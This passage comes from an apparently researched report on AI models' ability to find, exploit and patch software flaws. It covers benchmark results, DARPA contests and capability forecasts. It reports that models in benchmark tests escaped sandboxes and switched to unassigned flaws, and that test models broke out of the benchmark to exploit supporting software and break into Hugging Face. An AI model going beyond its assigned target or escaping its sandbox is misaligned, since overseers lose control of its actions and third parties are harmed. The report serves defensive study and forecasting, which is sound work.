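The sandbox was the main barrier. Mythos Preview escaped it on 21 of the 35 flaws where it had gained a primitive, while the eight public models escaped it on only two flaws in total. When Lee and Brumley ran GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's own coding tool, it also ran its own code by exploiting one flaw.

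An average try with Mythos Preview cost about $204, so three tries at each of 41 flaws would cost about $25,000, or roughly $1,400 for each of the 18 flaws it fully exploited. That is well below Google's $10,000 reward. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) also describes a flaw for which the publicly known exploits worked only some of the time, while Mythos Preview built one that worked almost every time. The model's skill surprised Lee, a specialist who had privately discussed the same approach with another expert, because they had dismissed it as too complex.

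Published ExploitBench scores usually give the average share of the 16 abilities that a model demonstrated. In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Mosk (2026) reports scores of 57.2 for Mythos Preview, 40.7 for GPT-5.5 and 38.1 for Claude Opus 4.8, and credits them to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that tests models. A score of 57.2 does not mean the model could exploit 57% of the flaws. Lee and Brumley's count of 18 out of 41 is 44%, and even weak models get some credit for reaching the faulty code, since the patch shows them where it is.

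Scores for the same model also depend on who ran the test and how. The Decoder reports that Mythos Preview averaged 9.55 of the 16 abilities (60%) when working alone and 9.90 (62%) with occasional hints. Its coverage of a later Anthropic release lists the same model at 69% and its successor, Mythos 5, at 78%. Test conditions alone can therefore change a score by nine points, so a forecaster should compare models only within one tester's results.

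### Exploiting ordinary flaws

ExploitGym covers a much wider range of software. Wang and colleagues collected 898 flaws: 520 in ordinary programs from 161 open-source projects, 185 in V8, and 193 in the Linux kernel. They turned off the main protections and gave each model the source code, a description of the flaw, and an input that triggered it, but withheld the patch. Each model had one attempt per flaw, lasting up to two hours. To succeed, it had to retrieve a secret value that it could read only by running unauthorized code, and a second AI model had to confirm that the attack used the intended flaw.

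Mythos Preview exploited 157 flaws (17%) and GPT-5.5 exploited 120 (13%). GPT-5.4 exploited 54, and none of the other four models exploited more than 15. These percentages understate what the models can do, because some of the flaws probably can't be exploited. Nobody knows how many can, but ExploitGym's developers told Epoch AI that they would estimate 60–70% with protections off. If the true share is in the middle of that range, Mythos Preview exploited about 27% of the exploitable flaws.

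The time limit held back Mythos Preview, the stronger model, more than Opus 4.6. When Wang and colleagues allowed six hours, Opus 4.6 produced about 15 exploits in the first 30 minutes and then made almost no further progress. Mythos Preview was still adding exploits well after two hours, with no clear sign of leveling off.

They then turned the standard protections on and had the models repeat the tasks they had solved.

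| Model | Exploits with protections off | Exploits with protections on | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 | 29% |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 3 | 6% |
| Other four models combined | 38 | 0 | 0% |

The protections stopped most of the exploits. Some of the drop is probably chance, since a model that exploits a flaw once may fail on a second try under the same conditions. But the models that solved more tasks also still solved a larger share of them with the protections on. If that pattern continues, the protections will hold back future models less. Mythos Preview was the strongest model overall, but GPT-5.5 exploited more kernel flaws, 22 to 12. With the protections on, GPT-5.5 still exploited eight of its 22, and Mythos Preview three of its 12.

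With protections on, Mythos Preview exploited 44% of the V8 flaws in ExploitBench but only 17 of the 185 (9%) in ExploitGym. The choice of flaws accounts for much of the gap. ExploitBench uses flaws that experts know or strongly suspect to be exploitable, while ExploitGym includes many that may not be. ExploitBench also supplied the patch and allowed three tries. The higher figure is a better guide to what happens when a serious browser flaw becomes public. But an attacker with hundreds of flaws of uncertain value to choose from would still get plenty of exploits at a 9% success rate.

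The models did not always use the flaw they were given. Mythos Preview retrieved the secret value in 226 tasks, 69 of them through a different flaw, and GPT-5.5 retrieved it in 210, 90 of them through a different flaw. Usually the model found a more useful flaw nearby while studying the original one. In rarer cases it concluded that the original could not be exploited and looked for another. Researchers can measure discovery and exploitation separately, but a capable model that starts with one can easily switch to the other. According to Decipher's *Inside ExploitGym* (2026), models that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym in July 2026 also went outside the benchmark's boundaries, exploiting a zero-day in the supporting software and breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

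All these results come from models without their usual safety filters. When Wang and colleagues turned OpenAI's default filters back on, the filters blocked every attempt by GPT-5.5, 88% of them before the model took any action. That test used ordinary prompts, so it doesn't show how well the filters would stop someone trying to get around them.

Neither benchmark predicts how often real attacks would succeed. Lee and Brumley point out that an attacker also has to make the exploit work without knowing the victim's exact software version, avoid detection, and keep access afterwards.

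### Later models and newer flaws

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published less than four months after ExploitBench, reports a perfect score on the benchmark for a new model, GPT-6 Astra. The model's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives 78.5% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 70% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. On ExploitGym, GPT-6 Astra exploited 42.4% of the flaws, compared with 30.4% for Claude Mythos 5.1, 30.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 22.0% for Opus 5. If about 65% of the flaws are exploitable, GPT-6 Astra exploited nearly two thirds of the exploitable ones. OpenAI removed the time limit for its own models, so these figures are not directly comparable with the earlier two-hour results.

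Both benchmarks use old flaws, and a model's training data may have included descriptions of some of them. Lee and Brumley's shifting memory layouts stop copied exploits from working, but a model could still have learned the general approach in training. OpenAI had the same concern and built a second version of ExploitBench from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 39.0% on it and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5%.

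The fall from 100% to 39% reflects more than memorization. The new test measures code execution in official Chrome releases as well as in V8, and OpenAI warns that some of the 20 flaws may not permit it. The 300-turn limit also mattered, since GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose to 11.5% when it ran into fewer limits. That somewhat weakens Lee and Brumley's argument that earlier models failed because they lacked reasoning ability rather than turns. Still, a model that exploits several recent flaws in a heavily protected browser must be doing more than recalling old articles. GPT-6 Astra also discovered and used two zero-days during the same test.

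Cheng and colleagues found similar evidence in smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. They tested models on 12 flaws whose real-world exploits were reported only after the models' training data ended. Mythos Preview exploited all 12 in simulation, with up to eight tries at each. Memorization cannot explain this result, but it is only weak evidence about hardened software, because smart contracts are usually much smaller than a browser engine.

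### Exploits as proof

Defenders also use exploits. Decipher explains that security teams build them in controlled settings to judge how serious a flaw is, test defenses and develop patches. Exploits are especially useful for checking the output of AI models. In Fort's experiment, models that only read code often reported a flaw in a function that had already been fixed. An exploit that works on the old version and fails on the new one is much harder to dismiss than such a report, and a maintainer can run it without first following the model's reasoning.

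Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, and the maintainers of curl both remarked on how few false alarms Mythos Preview produced. Epoch AI attributes this partly to the model's skill at building exploits, which lets it check its own findings. In curl, four of its five findings were false alarms, which is a small number but a large share. A tool that reported only flaws it could exploit would presumably have a lower rate of false alarms, but it would leave out real flaws that it failed to exploit.

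Wang and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often gave up early after deciding that a flaw was not exploitable. The two models exploited 7 and 12 flaws, while Mythos Preview exploited 157 from the same set, so many of the flaws on which the weaker models failed were exploitable. A failed attempt is therefore only weak evidence that a flaw is safe, though a working exploit does show that it is dangerous. Lee and Brumley suggest using the stages of their ladder to decide which flaws to repair first. A flaw that an AI agent can take all the way to running its own code would be repaired before one that the same agent can only use to cause a crash.

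Defenders need less from an exploit than attackers do. A defender can test an exploit on a copy of the software with the protections turned off and still prove that the flaw is real, while an attacker has to defeat whatever protections the victim's machine has. By Wang and colleagues' counts, Mythos Preview could have given defenders this kind of proof for 157 flaws, but only 45 of its exploits worked against the standard protections. This advantage could shrink, because Wang and colleagues warn that a skilled attacker could finish an exploit that a model had left incomplete.

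The version of GPT-6 Astra that OpenAI released to the public refuses to create exploits, even to demonstrate that a flaw exists. OpenAI plans to relax this restriction through a program for defenders. Until then, a volunteer maintainer with the public version can ask it to review code and write patches, but not to prove its findings by writing exploits.

### Chains of minor flaws

Sorting flaws by severity is harder when an attacker can combine them. One flaw might reveal where a program keeps its data, and another might let an attacker change a small piece of memory without knowing what is there. Together they could be enough for an attack, even if each looks minor alone. Epoch AI notes that Cloudflare and the security company Palo Alto Networks both saw Mythos Preview combine low-severity flaws into high-severity exploits. The two companies used the results to decide which low-severity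 flaws needed fixing.

The number of combinations grows much faster than the number of flaws. A program with 40 known minor flaws has 40 × 39 / 2 = 780 pairs, and far more sequences of three or four. Most would be useless, but checking them requires patience and broad knowledge of the program, so it took a lot of skilled people's time when only experts could do it. If models make this checking much easier, a backlog of minor flaws becomes more dangerous even if nobody finds new ones.

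Defenders can break a chain by repairing any one of its flaws, but the attacker may have a substitute for the repaired flaw. A maintainer who rates each report separately may also miss that two of the reported flaws can be chained. It would be better to rate each flaw by what an attacker could do by combining it with others, though this requires the same skill with exploits that an attacker needs.

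OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra built such chains against hardened software during tests by experts. In a browser, opening a single file let the model's exploit escape the sandbox and run commands on the computer. In an operating system, the model combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user's access to full control. OpenAI does not say how serious each flaw was alone or how many attempts failed. ExploitBench and ExploitGym both start from one assigned flaw, so their scores are at best an indirect measure of how well a model can build chains.

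## Autonomy: what machines did without people in contests and in practice

ExploitGym and ExploitBench gave each model a known flaw, a prepared copy of the program and a way to check for success. Outside a test, someone has to supply these things. How much of the work a machine did therefore depends on who chose the target, who prepared it so that the machine could run and test it, who confirmed that the finding was real, and who acted on it by installing a fix or launching an attack.

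In ordinary fuzzing, people choose the program and write a harness, a short piece of code that feeds the fuzzer's inputs to one part of the program. The fuzzer can then run for months unattended, but a person still has to decide whether a crash is a vulnerability and write the fix. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, ran two contests to automate more of this work.

### The Cyber Grand Challenge

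In the Cyber Grand Challenge, which ran from 2014 to 2016, each team built a cyber reasoning system, a machine that finds and patches flaws without human help. In this contest, the machines also had to exploit the flaws, which the organizers had planted in compiled programs that the machines had never seen.

The programs ran on DECREE, an operating system made for the contest. Programs use system calls to ask an operating system for services, such as opening a file. *Cyber Grand Shellphish* (Team Shellphish, 2017) explains that DECREE had only seven system calls, while Linux has several hundred. These seven let a program send, receive and wait for data, obtain and release memory, get random numbers, and stop. A program could not store files. *Your tool works better than mine* (Trail of Bits, 2016) adds that DECREE had no threads or shared memory, which ordinary programs use to do several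 things at once. Many members of Shellphish, one of the finalists, thought this simplicity was the main reason the contest was possible at the time.

More than 100 teams registered and 28 took part in the June 2015 qualifier, according to LegitBS's *2016 DEF CON CTF Final Scores* (2016). The machines had 24 hours to analyze 131 programs. Price, Zhivich and colleagues, who designed the scoring, describe it in *House Rules* (2018). A repaired program that still worked and resisted every attack earned two points, or four if the machine also demonstrated the flaw in the original. A machine that only attacked earned nothing. Shellphish built its entry in two and a half weeks, and although the entry was very unstable, it was one of the seven that qualified.

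The final took place in Las Vegas on August 4, 2016. Lunge Technology's *Cyber Grand Challenge*, an archive of the event, records 96 rounds in just over nine hours. The machines had no connection to the outside, so their builders could not help them. Each machine defended its own copies of the programs and attacked its rivals' copies. For each program in each round, it scored

100 × availability × security × attack.

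Availability ranged from 0 to 1 and fell if a repair slowed the program or broke some of its functions. Security was 2 if no rival exploited the program in that round and 1 otherwise. The attack term was 1 plus the share of the six rivals that the machine exploited. A machine that repaired its program perfectly and exploited three of its six rivals would therefore earn 100 × 1 × 2 × 1.5 = 300 points. Installing a repair took the program out of service for one round, so the machine earned no points for that program in that round, and rivals received a copy of the repaired version to study.

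### What doing nothing would have earned

The following table gives the final scores and an estimate of what a machine would have scored if it had connected and then never patched or attacked anything. The estimate comes from fuzyll (2016), who analyzed the published round data.

| Machine | Points |
|---|---|
| Mayhem | 270,042 |
| Xandra | 262,036 |
| Idle machine (hypothetical) | 258,500 |
| Mechanical Phish (Shellphish) | 254,452 |
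| Rubeus | 251,759 |
| Galactica | 247,534 |
| Jima | 246,437 |
| Crspy | 236,248 |

A machine that did nothing would have come third and won $750,000. In each round, it would have earned 200 points for each program that nobody could exploit and 100 for each that somebody could. Counting each program once for every round in which the machines had to defend it gives 1,422 cases over the whole final. The idle machine's total score implies that a rival had a successful exploit in only 259 of them, or 18%.

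Fuzyll's estimate may miss exploits that failed against every patched rival, and so never scored, but would have worked against an idle one. Shellphish made its own estimate by assuming that a program stayed exploited in every round after the first successful attack on it. That gave 255,678 points, which is still third place. Shellphish also doubts that repairs kept many exploits out of the data, because Mayhem repaired only ten programs and left the rest open to attack.

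Fuzyll reports that Mayhem did nothing for about the last 30 rounds of the final because data took too long to reach it, and Shellphish found that Mayhem's last successful attack came in round 49. Fuzyll's scores for each round show that Mayhem won because of its early lead. It gained 11,927 points on the hypothetical idle machine in the first 38 rounds. It never outscored the idle machine in the other 58, but its rivals did little better. Xandra, in second place, gained only 438 points on the idle machine in those rounds.

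A machine that repaired a program before any attack gave up 200 points for the lost round, and saved 100 points in each later round in which the repair stopped an attack. If 70% of programs were successfully attacked, as Shellphish expected, perfect repairs would have to stop attacks in about three rounds on each of those programs to recover the points lost by repairing every program. But according to Price and colleagues, the machines exploited only 20 of the 82 programs, or 24%. At that rate, the repairs would have to stop attacks in about eight rounds on each exploited program.

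Shellphish's machine patched nearly every program and lost about 17,000 points to downtime. Ten of its patches broke the program, and seven more slowed the program too much. Shellphish calculates that its machine would have come second if it had never patched, and first if it had patched each program only after attacking it.

These results depended on the organizers' scoring rules. A successful attack only halved a program's score for one round, whereas a hospital can't undo the loss of its patients' records. The idle machine's score is therefore weak evidence about the value of patching, but good evidence that working exploits were scarce. Fuzyll similarly blames the difficulty of the problem and the incompleteness of the machines more than the design of the game. Price and colleagues think teams might have had more reason to defend if the organizers had attacked every program with their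 own exploits, as they had done in the qualifier.

The machines did have some impressive successes. Zurier (2016), in *Team With Carnegie Mellon Roots Wins Machine Hacking Contest*, reports that six of the seven machines patched a challenge based on SQL Slammer, a worm that disabled 75,000 computers in under ten minutes in 2003. Six also patched one based on Heartbleed, a flaw that had exposed about half a million secure web servers, although only one could demonstrate the flaw. The patches took minutes. Exploitation was harder than discovery here too. Shellphish's machine found exploitable crashes in more than 40 programs but produced only 15 exploits, partly because the machine itself had bugs.

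### Mayhem against people

The next day Mayhem entered the DEF CON Capture the Flag tournament, in which some of the world's best hacking teams attack and defend software. It finished last of 15, with 72,047 points. The team just above it had 73,368 and the winner, PPP, had 113,555. These are corrected scores, because the organizer, LegitBS, had failed to rerun some exploits during the event.

Mayhem finished last, as DARPA expected. DARPA (2016) quotes Mike Walker, who ran the Cyber Grand Challenge, as saying that any other finish would be shocking. But Mayhem was ahead of some human teams on two of the three days, according to Brumley (2018) in *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy*. Brumley also recalls that PPP's members suspected one line of code but couldn't work out how to exploit it, while Mayhem produced an exploit in a fraction of a second. He co-founded the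 company that built Mayhem and was faculty mentor to PPP, so he had a stake in both sides.

The close finish makes machines look nearer to human experts than they were in general. That year's tournament used DECREE and the Cyber Grand Challenge rules so that a machine could take part, and the human teams had to adapt to an unfamiliar format. Mayhem also had some human attention. In ForAllSecure's *Can a Machine Think Like A Hacker?*, its team captain recalls sitting there to make sure it ran smoothly.

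### Why the result did not carry over

DARPA hoped that automation would mainly help defenders. In DARPA's *“Mayhem” Declared Preliminary Winner of Historic Cyber Grand Challenge* (2016), Walker was confident that the contest would hasten the day when attackers lose their inherent advantage. Two years later, DARPA (2018) announced CHESS, a program in which people and computers would look for flaws together. DARPA's *Computers and Humans Exploring Software Security* explains that some kinds of flaws depend on subtle meaning and context that automation could not account for. Human experts would handle the abstract problems, according to Defense One's *DARPA Wants to Merge Human and Computer Cyber Defenders* (2018). Even in 2026, when machines were finding flaws faster than people could fix them, defenders had still not gained the advantage DARPA had hoped for.

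In the Cyber Grand Challenge, people chose and prepared the targets, and machines did everything else, including proving their own findings and deciding when to install repairs. The organizers made this possible by removing most of the difficulties that keep people involved in ordinary software security.

A referee could verify exploits automatically. To demonstrate control of a program, an exploit had to crash it with agreed values in two of the processor's registers, which hold the data it is working on. To demonstrate data theft, it had to read four bytes from a page of secret data that was always at the same address. Ordinary software has no such markers, and many of its flaws, such as letting one customer see another's invoices, don't involve a crash or a memory error.

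Repairs were almost as easy to judge. Each program's author supplied a generator that could produce thousands of tests of what the program should do. These tests amounted to a specification that a machine could check, and few maintainers have anything so complete. A repair also went live two rounds, or about 11 minutes, after a machine submitted it. The phone owner with Larkpix had to wait for the phone maker, and the fix was installed 70 days after it was made in the source code.

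The programs were also small. Price and colleagues wanted machines to correct each specific error, so they penalized repairs that used more memory or processing time. To keep trivial increases from triggering the penalty in tiny programs, they padded the programs with unnecessary data and calculations. Teams could remove the padding and use the freed memory and processing time for general protections that left the original error in place. Such protections can be valuable, but using them this way made the contest a poorer test of whether machines could diagnose the flaws.

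The methods themselves worked on some ordinary software. Brumley reports that a Carnegie Mellon group had run Mayhem on 37,391 programs from Debian, a version of Linux, for about five minutes each. Mayhem found 13,875 new bugs, at 28 cents each, and produced 250 exploits that gave an attacker a command line, at $21 each. But only about 2% of the bugs led to such an exploit, and five minutes is long enough to find only the easiest flaws in a large program. The full sequence, in which a machine went from an unfamiliar program to a repair in use without consulting a person, did not carry over from the contests to ordinary software.

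### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA's next contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, ran from 2023 to 2025 and used real open-source software. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) is the first systematic analysis of the contest, based on the code of all seven finalists and the organizers' records. The group that wrote it includes organizers and members of three finalist teams, including the winner.

In the final, the seven systems worked for about 143 hours without human help. They examined 53 projects written in C and Java, drawn from software such as curl, Wireshark and programs used in healthcare. Each team could spend $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models. The organizers had planted 63 flaws, most of them new variations on old ones so that a model couldn't recall the answer from its training data. In 32 of the 48 scored projects, the systems also received a recent change to the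 code and had to find flaws it introduced, while in the other 16 a flaw could be anywhere in the code.

The systems did not attack each other. To prove a flaw, a system only had to submit an input that triggered it, usually by causing a crash, so the contest provides little evidence about exploitation. A proof was worth up to two points and a patch up to six.

DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the seven systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%). At the semifinal a year earlier, the figures were 37% and 25%. DARPA first counted 70 planted flaws and later corrected the total, so early accounts, including the winning team's report, *ATLANTIS* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025), give lower percentages. That report shows that the winning system, Atlantis, found 43 flaws by itself. This is the best guide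 to what a user of one system could have expected, because the total of 54 combines the results of seven.

Every team's system also found at least one flaw that nobody had planted. In August 2025 DARPA counted 18 such flaws and 11 patches. Zhang and colleagues later worked with the full records and counted 25 flaws in ten projects, 12 of them patched.

DARPA puts the average cost at about $152 per task and compares this with rewards for human finders, which range from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. This comparison makes the machines look cheaper than they are, because companies usually pay such rewards only for confirmed flaws, while a task may not produce one, and because the $152 excludes each team's two years of engineering. Even so, running costs are unlikely to limit the use of such systems if they stay near this level.

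### What decided the ranking

Atlantis scored 392.8 points and the runner-up, Buttercup, scored 219.4. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gaps between teams to whether their systems kept running. The Wireshark project produced about a terabyte of compiled files. These files probably filled the disks of Buttercup and third-placed RoboDuck, and both systems stopped scoring about halfway through. Another system ran out of memory after submitting more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw. A fourth system lost most of its patch points because of a software error, and even Atlantis silently failed on one group of Java projects.

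Zhang and colleagues ran simple tools on each planted flaw in a laboratory to measure how hard the flaws were. Ordinary fuzzing found 34 of the 63, and a basic AI agent correctly patched 31 when given an input that triggered the flaw. They conclude that a system that reliably did only these two things would have finished in the top three.

Language models extended what the systems could find. Together, the finalists found 22 planted flaws that fuzzing had missed in the laboratory. In 15 of those cases, the system had received a recent code change, which indicated roughly where to look. This fits Semgrep's finding that models do much better once someone has narrowed the search.

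An attentive operator could probably have fixed Mayhem's breakdown in 2016 and most of the 2025 failures during the contests. The rules required full autonomy, which few real users need. The scores therefore understate what the same systems could do with one person watching them, whether for attack or defense. A forecaster who waits for a fully autonomous machine may miss the point at which one person can supervise hundreds of searches.

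People still did much of the work before the contest began. The organizers chose the projects, supplied 301 harnesses for them, and excluded the five projects without a harness from the scoring. They also persuaded Anthropic to more than quadruple its limits on how fast teams could use its models. Zhang and colleagues list writing harnesses and building unfamiliar software among the tasks that future contests should give to machines.

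Machines could confirm that a flaw existed by triggering it, but they had more trouble showing that a reported flaw did not exist. The organizers sent out 13 warnings like those static analysis produces, of which eight were real and five were false. The best system judged ten correctly. Three teams relied mainly on matching warnings to flaws they had already triggered, a method that could never show a warning was false.

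### Automatic patches

DARPA reports that the systems submitted patches in an average of 45 minutes. A patch had to stop the original input from triggering the bug and let the program still pass its tests. Software can check both conditions, but a patch can meet them and still be wrong. Suppose a machine repaired Larkpix by rejecting pictures wider than 5,000 pixels. The researcher's malformed file would no longer crash it, and every test with a normal picture would pass, but a narrower malformed file would still spill into neighboring memory.

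Zhang and colleagues found many errors of this sort. They gave each of two general patching agents all 63 flaws, with up to nine attempts at each, and had experts read the patches that passed every automatic check. One agent, Anthropic's Claude Code, produced passing patches for 53 flaws, but the experts found the repair wrong for 20 of those (38%). The other agent produced passing patches for 57 flaws, and the experts found the repair wrong for 26 (46%). Some patches hid the crash without correcting its cause, and others blocked only one of several routes to the flaw. One changed the colors at the edges of images, and another introduced a memory leak.

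The better contest systems checked their patches more thoroughly. Some tested each patch against several triggering inputs, fuzzed the patched program for a few minutes, or had a model review the repair. About 84% of Atlantis's patches and 79% of Buttercup's were correct. Shellphish's new system had no incorrect patches, perhaps because it filtered them so strictly. Only 32% of RoboDuck's patches were correct, mostly because of bursts of bad submissions on one or two projects, but it still came third.

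RoboDuck could do so because the contest's penalty for errors was small. A system that was wrong half the time lost only 6% of its score on that project. A volunteer maintainer who received one bad patch for every good one would have to check them all, and might soon stop reading them.

Every system and both agents failed on seven planted flaws. Four were infinite loops, which make a program hang instead of crash. A crash report usually shows where the program failed, and without one the patching tools had little information for locating the flaw. However, three systems patched flaws in the network tool shadowsocks that they had not been able to trigger. The same mistake occurred five times in one long function, and the systems recognized the pattern and repaired every instance.

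Generating patches was much cheaper than checking them. Zhang and colleagues spent $119.53 in model fees to generate patches with Claude Code and about a week of expert labor reviewing them. The contest organizers also had people assess the patches before awarding final scores. When the systems found real flaws, people reported them privately to the maintainers.

### Models in 2026

Zhang and colleagues expect stronger models to allow simpler systems with more autonomy. Shellphish's 2025 system had 53 components, whereas Anthropic's searches with Mythos Preview used little more than copies of one model and a short request. People no longer had to write a harness for every part of the program they wanted to search, so the machine now did most of the preparation.

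People still usually choose the target, but this is increasingly a restriction they impose rather than a limit on what models can do. Anthropic chose the projects for Mythos Preview to scan, but during OpenAI's tests, models went beyond the target they were given and broke into Hugging Face.

Models and people now share the work of confirming findings. A model can discard weak reports and sometimes prove a flaw is real by exploiting it, but Anthropic still has outside security firms check reports before maintainers receive them. Zhang and colleagues note that systems built only on language models still produce made-up findings and give different answers on different runs.

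At least in defense, acting on a finding is the step most clearly left to people. A person decides to send the report, a maintainer decides whether to accept a patch, a phone maker decides when to ship it, and the phone's owner may have to install it. A model can write the patch, but even the stronger systems of 2025 got roughly one patch in five wrong, so maintainers have good reason to keep deciding which patches to accept.

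Attackers don't need a maintainer's consent or a correct patch. They can often confirm a flaw by trying the exploit, and a failed attempt may do them little harm unless it alerts the defender. As machines take over choosing, preparing and confirming, both sides get faster, but defenders still have most of the work that must wait for a person.

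## Rate of progress: trends, extrapolations and how earlier forecasts fared

Researchers usually measure AI progress by a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human expert time, that the model completes at a stated success rate. A model with a three-hour horizon at 50% succeeds about half the time at tasks that take an expert three hours. The model itself may take more or less time. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, developed the method for software engineering, and other researchers have applied it to hacking.

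### How to measure a time horizon

Testers collect tasks of very different lengths, time or estimate how long an expert needs for each, and record which ones the model completes. They then fit a curve that shows how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Peters (2025), in *extending cyber task horizons*, recalls doing this for hacking in June 2025 with five sets of tasks. Exam designers use the same kind of curve to compare students who took different tests:

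P(success) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−a(θ − β)</sup>).

Here θ is the model's ability, β is the difficulty of the task, and *a* sets how sharply the chance of success changes with difficulty. Peters explains that METR's key idea was to measure difficulty by how long a task takes a human. When ability equals difficulty, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is 50%, so the task length at that point is the model's 50% horizon.

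Suppose a model completes half of the tasks that take an expert 3.2 hours, and its odds of success halve each time task length doubles.

| Human expert time | Odds of success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 6.4 hours | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| 3.2 hours | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1.6 hours | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 48 minutes | 4 to 1 | 80% |

This model has a 50% horizon of 3.2 hours and an 80% horizon of 48 minutes, so horizons can be compared only at the same success rate. An attacker who can retry can make good use of a model that succeeds half the time, but a company that wants a model to install patches unsupervised needs a much higher rate.

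The human times are a weak point of the study. Peters estimated most of them with help from an AI model. For the hardest set of tasks, Peters used the time the first team took to solve each one in an international competition. Ordinary professionals would probably need longer, which would make the study's horizons too short.

### Estimates of the doubling time

Peters plotted the 50% horizons of leading models against their release dates. The best models of mid-2025 had a horizon of six minutes, and horizons had doubled about every five months. Each model had only one attempt per task, and OpenAI's o4-mini came out slightly ahead of the larger o3, probably by chance.

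Peters later founded Lyptus Research, an Australian nonprofit, and describes its first study in *3 months career transition into ai safety research software engineering*. Ten security professionals took part, which gave the human completion times a firmer basis. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the 50% horizon across 291 tasks grew from 30 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to a little over three hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex in 2026.

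The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, prefers to measure time horizons at an 80% success rate and limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens. Under these conditions, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 a horizon of 16 minutes, measured by how long tasks take human experts. AISI timed experts on over a third of its tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. It also used METR's data to calculate the doubling time of horizons in software engineering.

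| Estimate | Period | Success rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peters | 2019 to mid-2025 | 50% | about 5 months |
| Lyptus | since 2019 | 50% | 9.8 months |
| Lyptus | since 2024 | 50% | 5.7 months |
| AISI | up to November 2025 | 50% and 80% | 8 months |
| AISI | late 2024 to February 2026 | 80% | 4.7 months |
| METR data (software) | since late 2024 | 80% | 4.2 months |

The two estimates that start in 2019 differ by a factor of two, mainly because old models are hard to place on the scale. Extending Peters's line back to GPT-2 gives a horizon of less than a tenth of a second, whereas Lyptus measured 30 seconds. The horizon assigned to GPT-2 changes the slope of the whole trend line. Estimates for the period since 2024 agree more closely and are more useful for forecasting.

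AISI's February estimate doesn't depend on any single model, since leaving any one out still gives a doubling time of 4.1 to 5.0 months. But the next two models AISI reported on, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did much better than the trend. AISI could not say precisely how much better, because its tasks had become too easy. Only six of them take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time.

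More recent evidence comes from cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model must carry out a whole attack. One range, The Last Ones, represents a weakly defended company and would take an expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten attempts. AISI then built a much harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger defenses and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that those two models succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

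Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours and $429 in model usage on the test, while GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and $168. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and Constantin also notes a misconfiguration. We can't estimate a doubling time from success on one range. Still, models went from a weakly defended network in April to a hardened one in November, so progress evidently did not stall after Mythos Preview.

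### Extending the trend

If a horizon is now H and doubles every d months, then after t months it will be

H × 2<sup>t/d</sup>.

The following table starts from the 3.2 hours Lyptus measured for Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The last row uses AISI's doubling time, on the assumption that 50% and 80% horizons grow at the same rate.

| Doubling time | After 10 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|
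| 9.8 months | 6.5 hours | 17.5 hours |
| 5.7 months | 10.8 hours | 59 hours |
| 4.7 months | 14.0 hours | 110 hours |

The fastest forecast is about twice the slowest after ten months, in December 2026, and more than six times the slowest after two years. A forecast of a few months can still be useful when the doubling time is uncertain, but a forecast of several years depends mostly on which doubling time the forecaster chose.

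The starting point is also uncertain, because it depends on how many tokens the tester lets the model use. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.3 Codex had a horizon of 3.1 hours with two million tokens per task and 10.5 hours with ten million. That is 1.76 doublings, so using five times as many tokens lengthened the horizon as much as ten months of progress in the models would at a doubling time of 5.7 months.

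AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* explains why token budgets have become so important. Older models soon got stuck, so extra tokens helped them little. AISI and the testing company Irregular found that models released around November 2025 could benefit from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. These runs cost around $10 on average, a trivial sum for a serious attacker.

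Testers usually fix the budget so that they can compare models fairly. But if newer models benefit more from extra tokens, a small fixed budget limits them more than it limits older ones, so it makes progress look slower as well as making every horizon look shorter. Forecasters should therefore state the budget, and those concerned with attackers should use one that an attacker would find worth spending.

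Results on The Last Ones show how much the token budget can affect a forecast's apparent accuracy. Extrapolating from a 3.2-hour horizon in February 2026 with a doubling time of 5.7 months gives a 20-hour horizon in about May 2027. Mythos Preview completed the range's 20-hour attack more than half the time in spring 2026, apparently a year early, but AISI allowed it up to 100 million tokens. If the extrapolation starts instead from the 10.5-hour horizon at ten million tokens, it reaches 20 hours in July 2026, and most of the apparent error disappears. The comparison is rough because a single undefended range may be easier or harder than a typical 20-hour task.

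### Epoch AI's index

Epoch AI's Cyber-ECI tracks progress by combining scores from about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index, without using how long tasks take humans. Epoch adjusts some benchmarks for tasks that are probably impossible, for example by treating 65% on ExploitGym as a perfect score.

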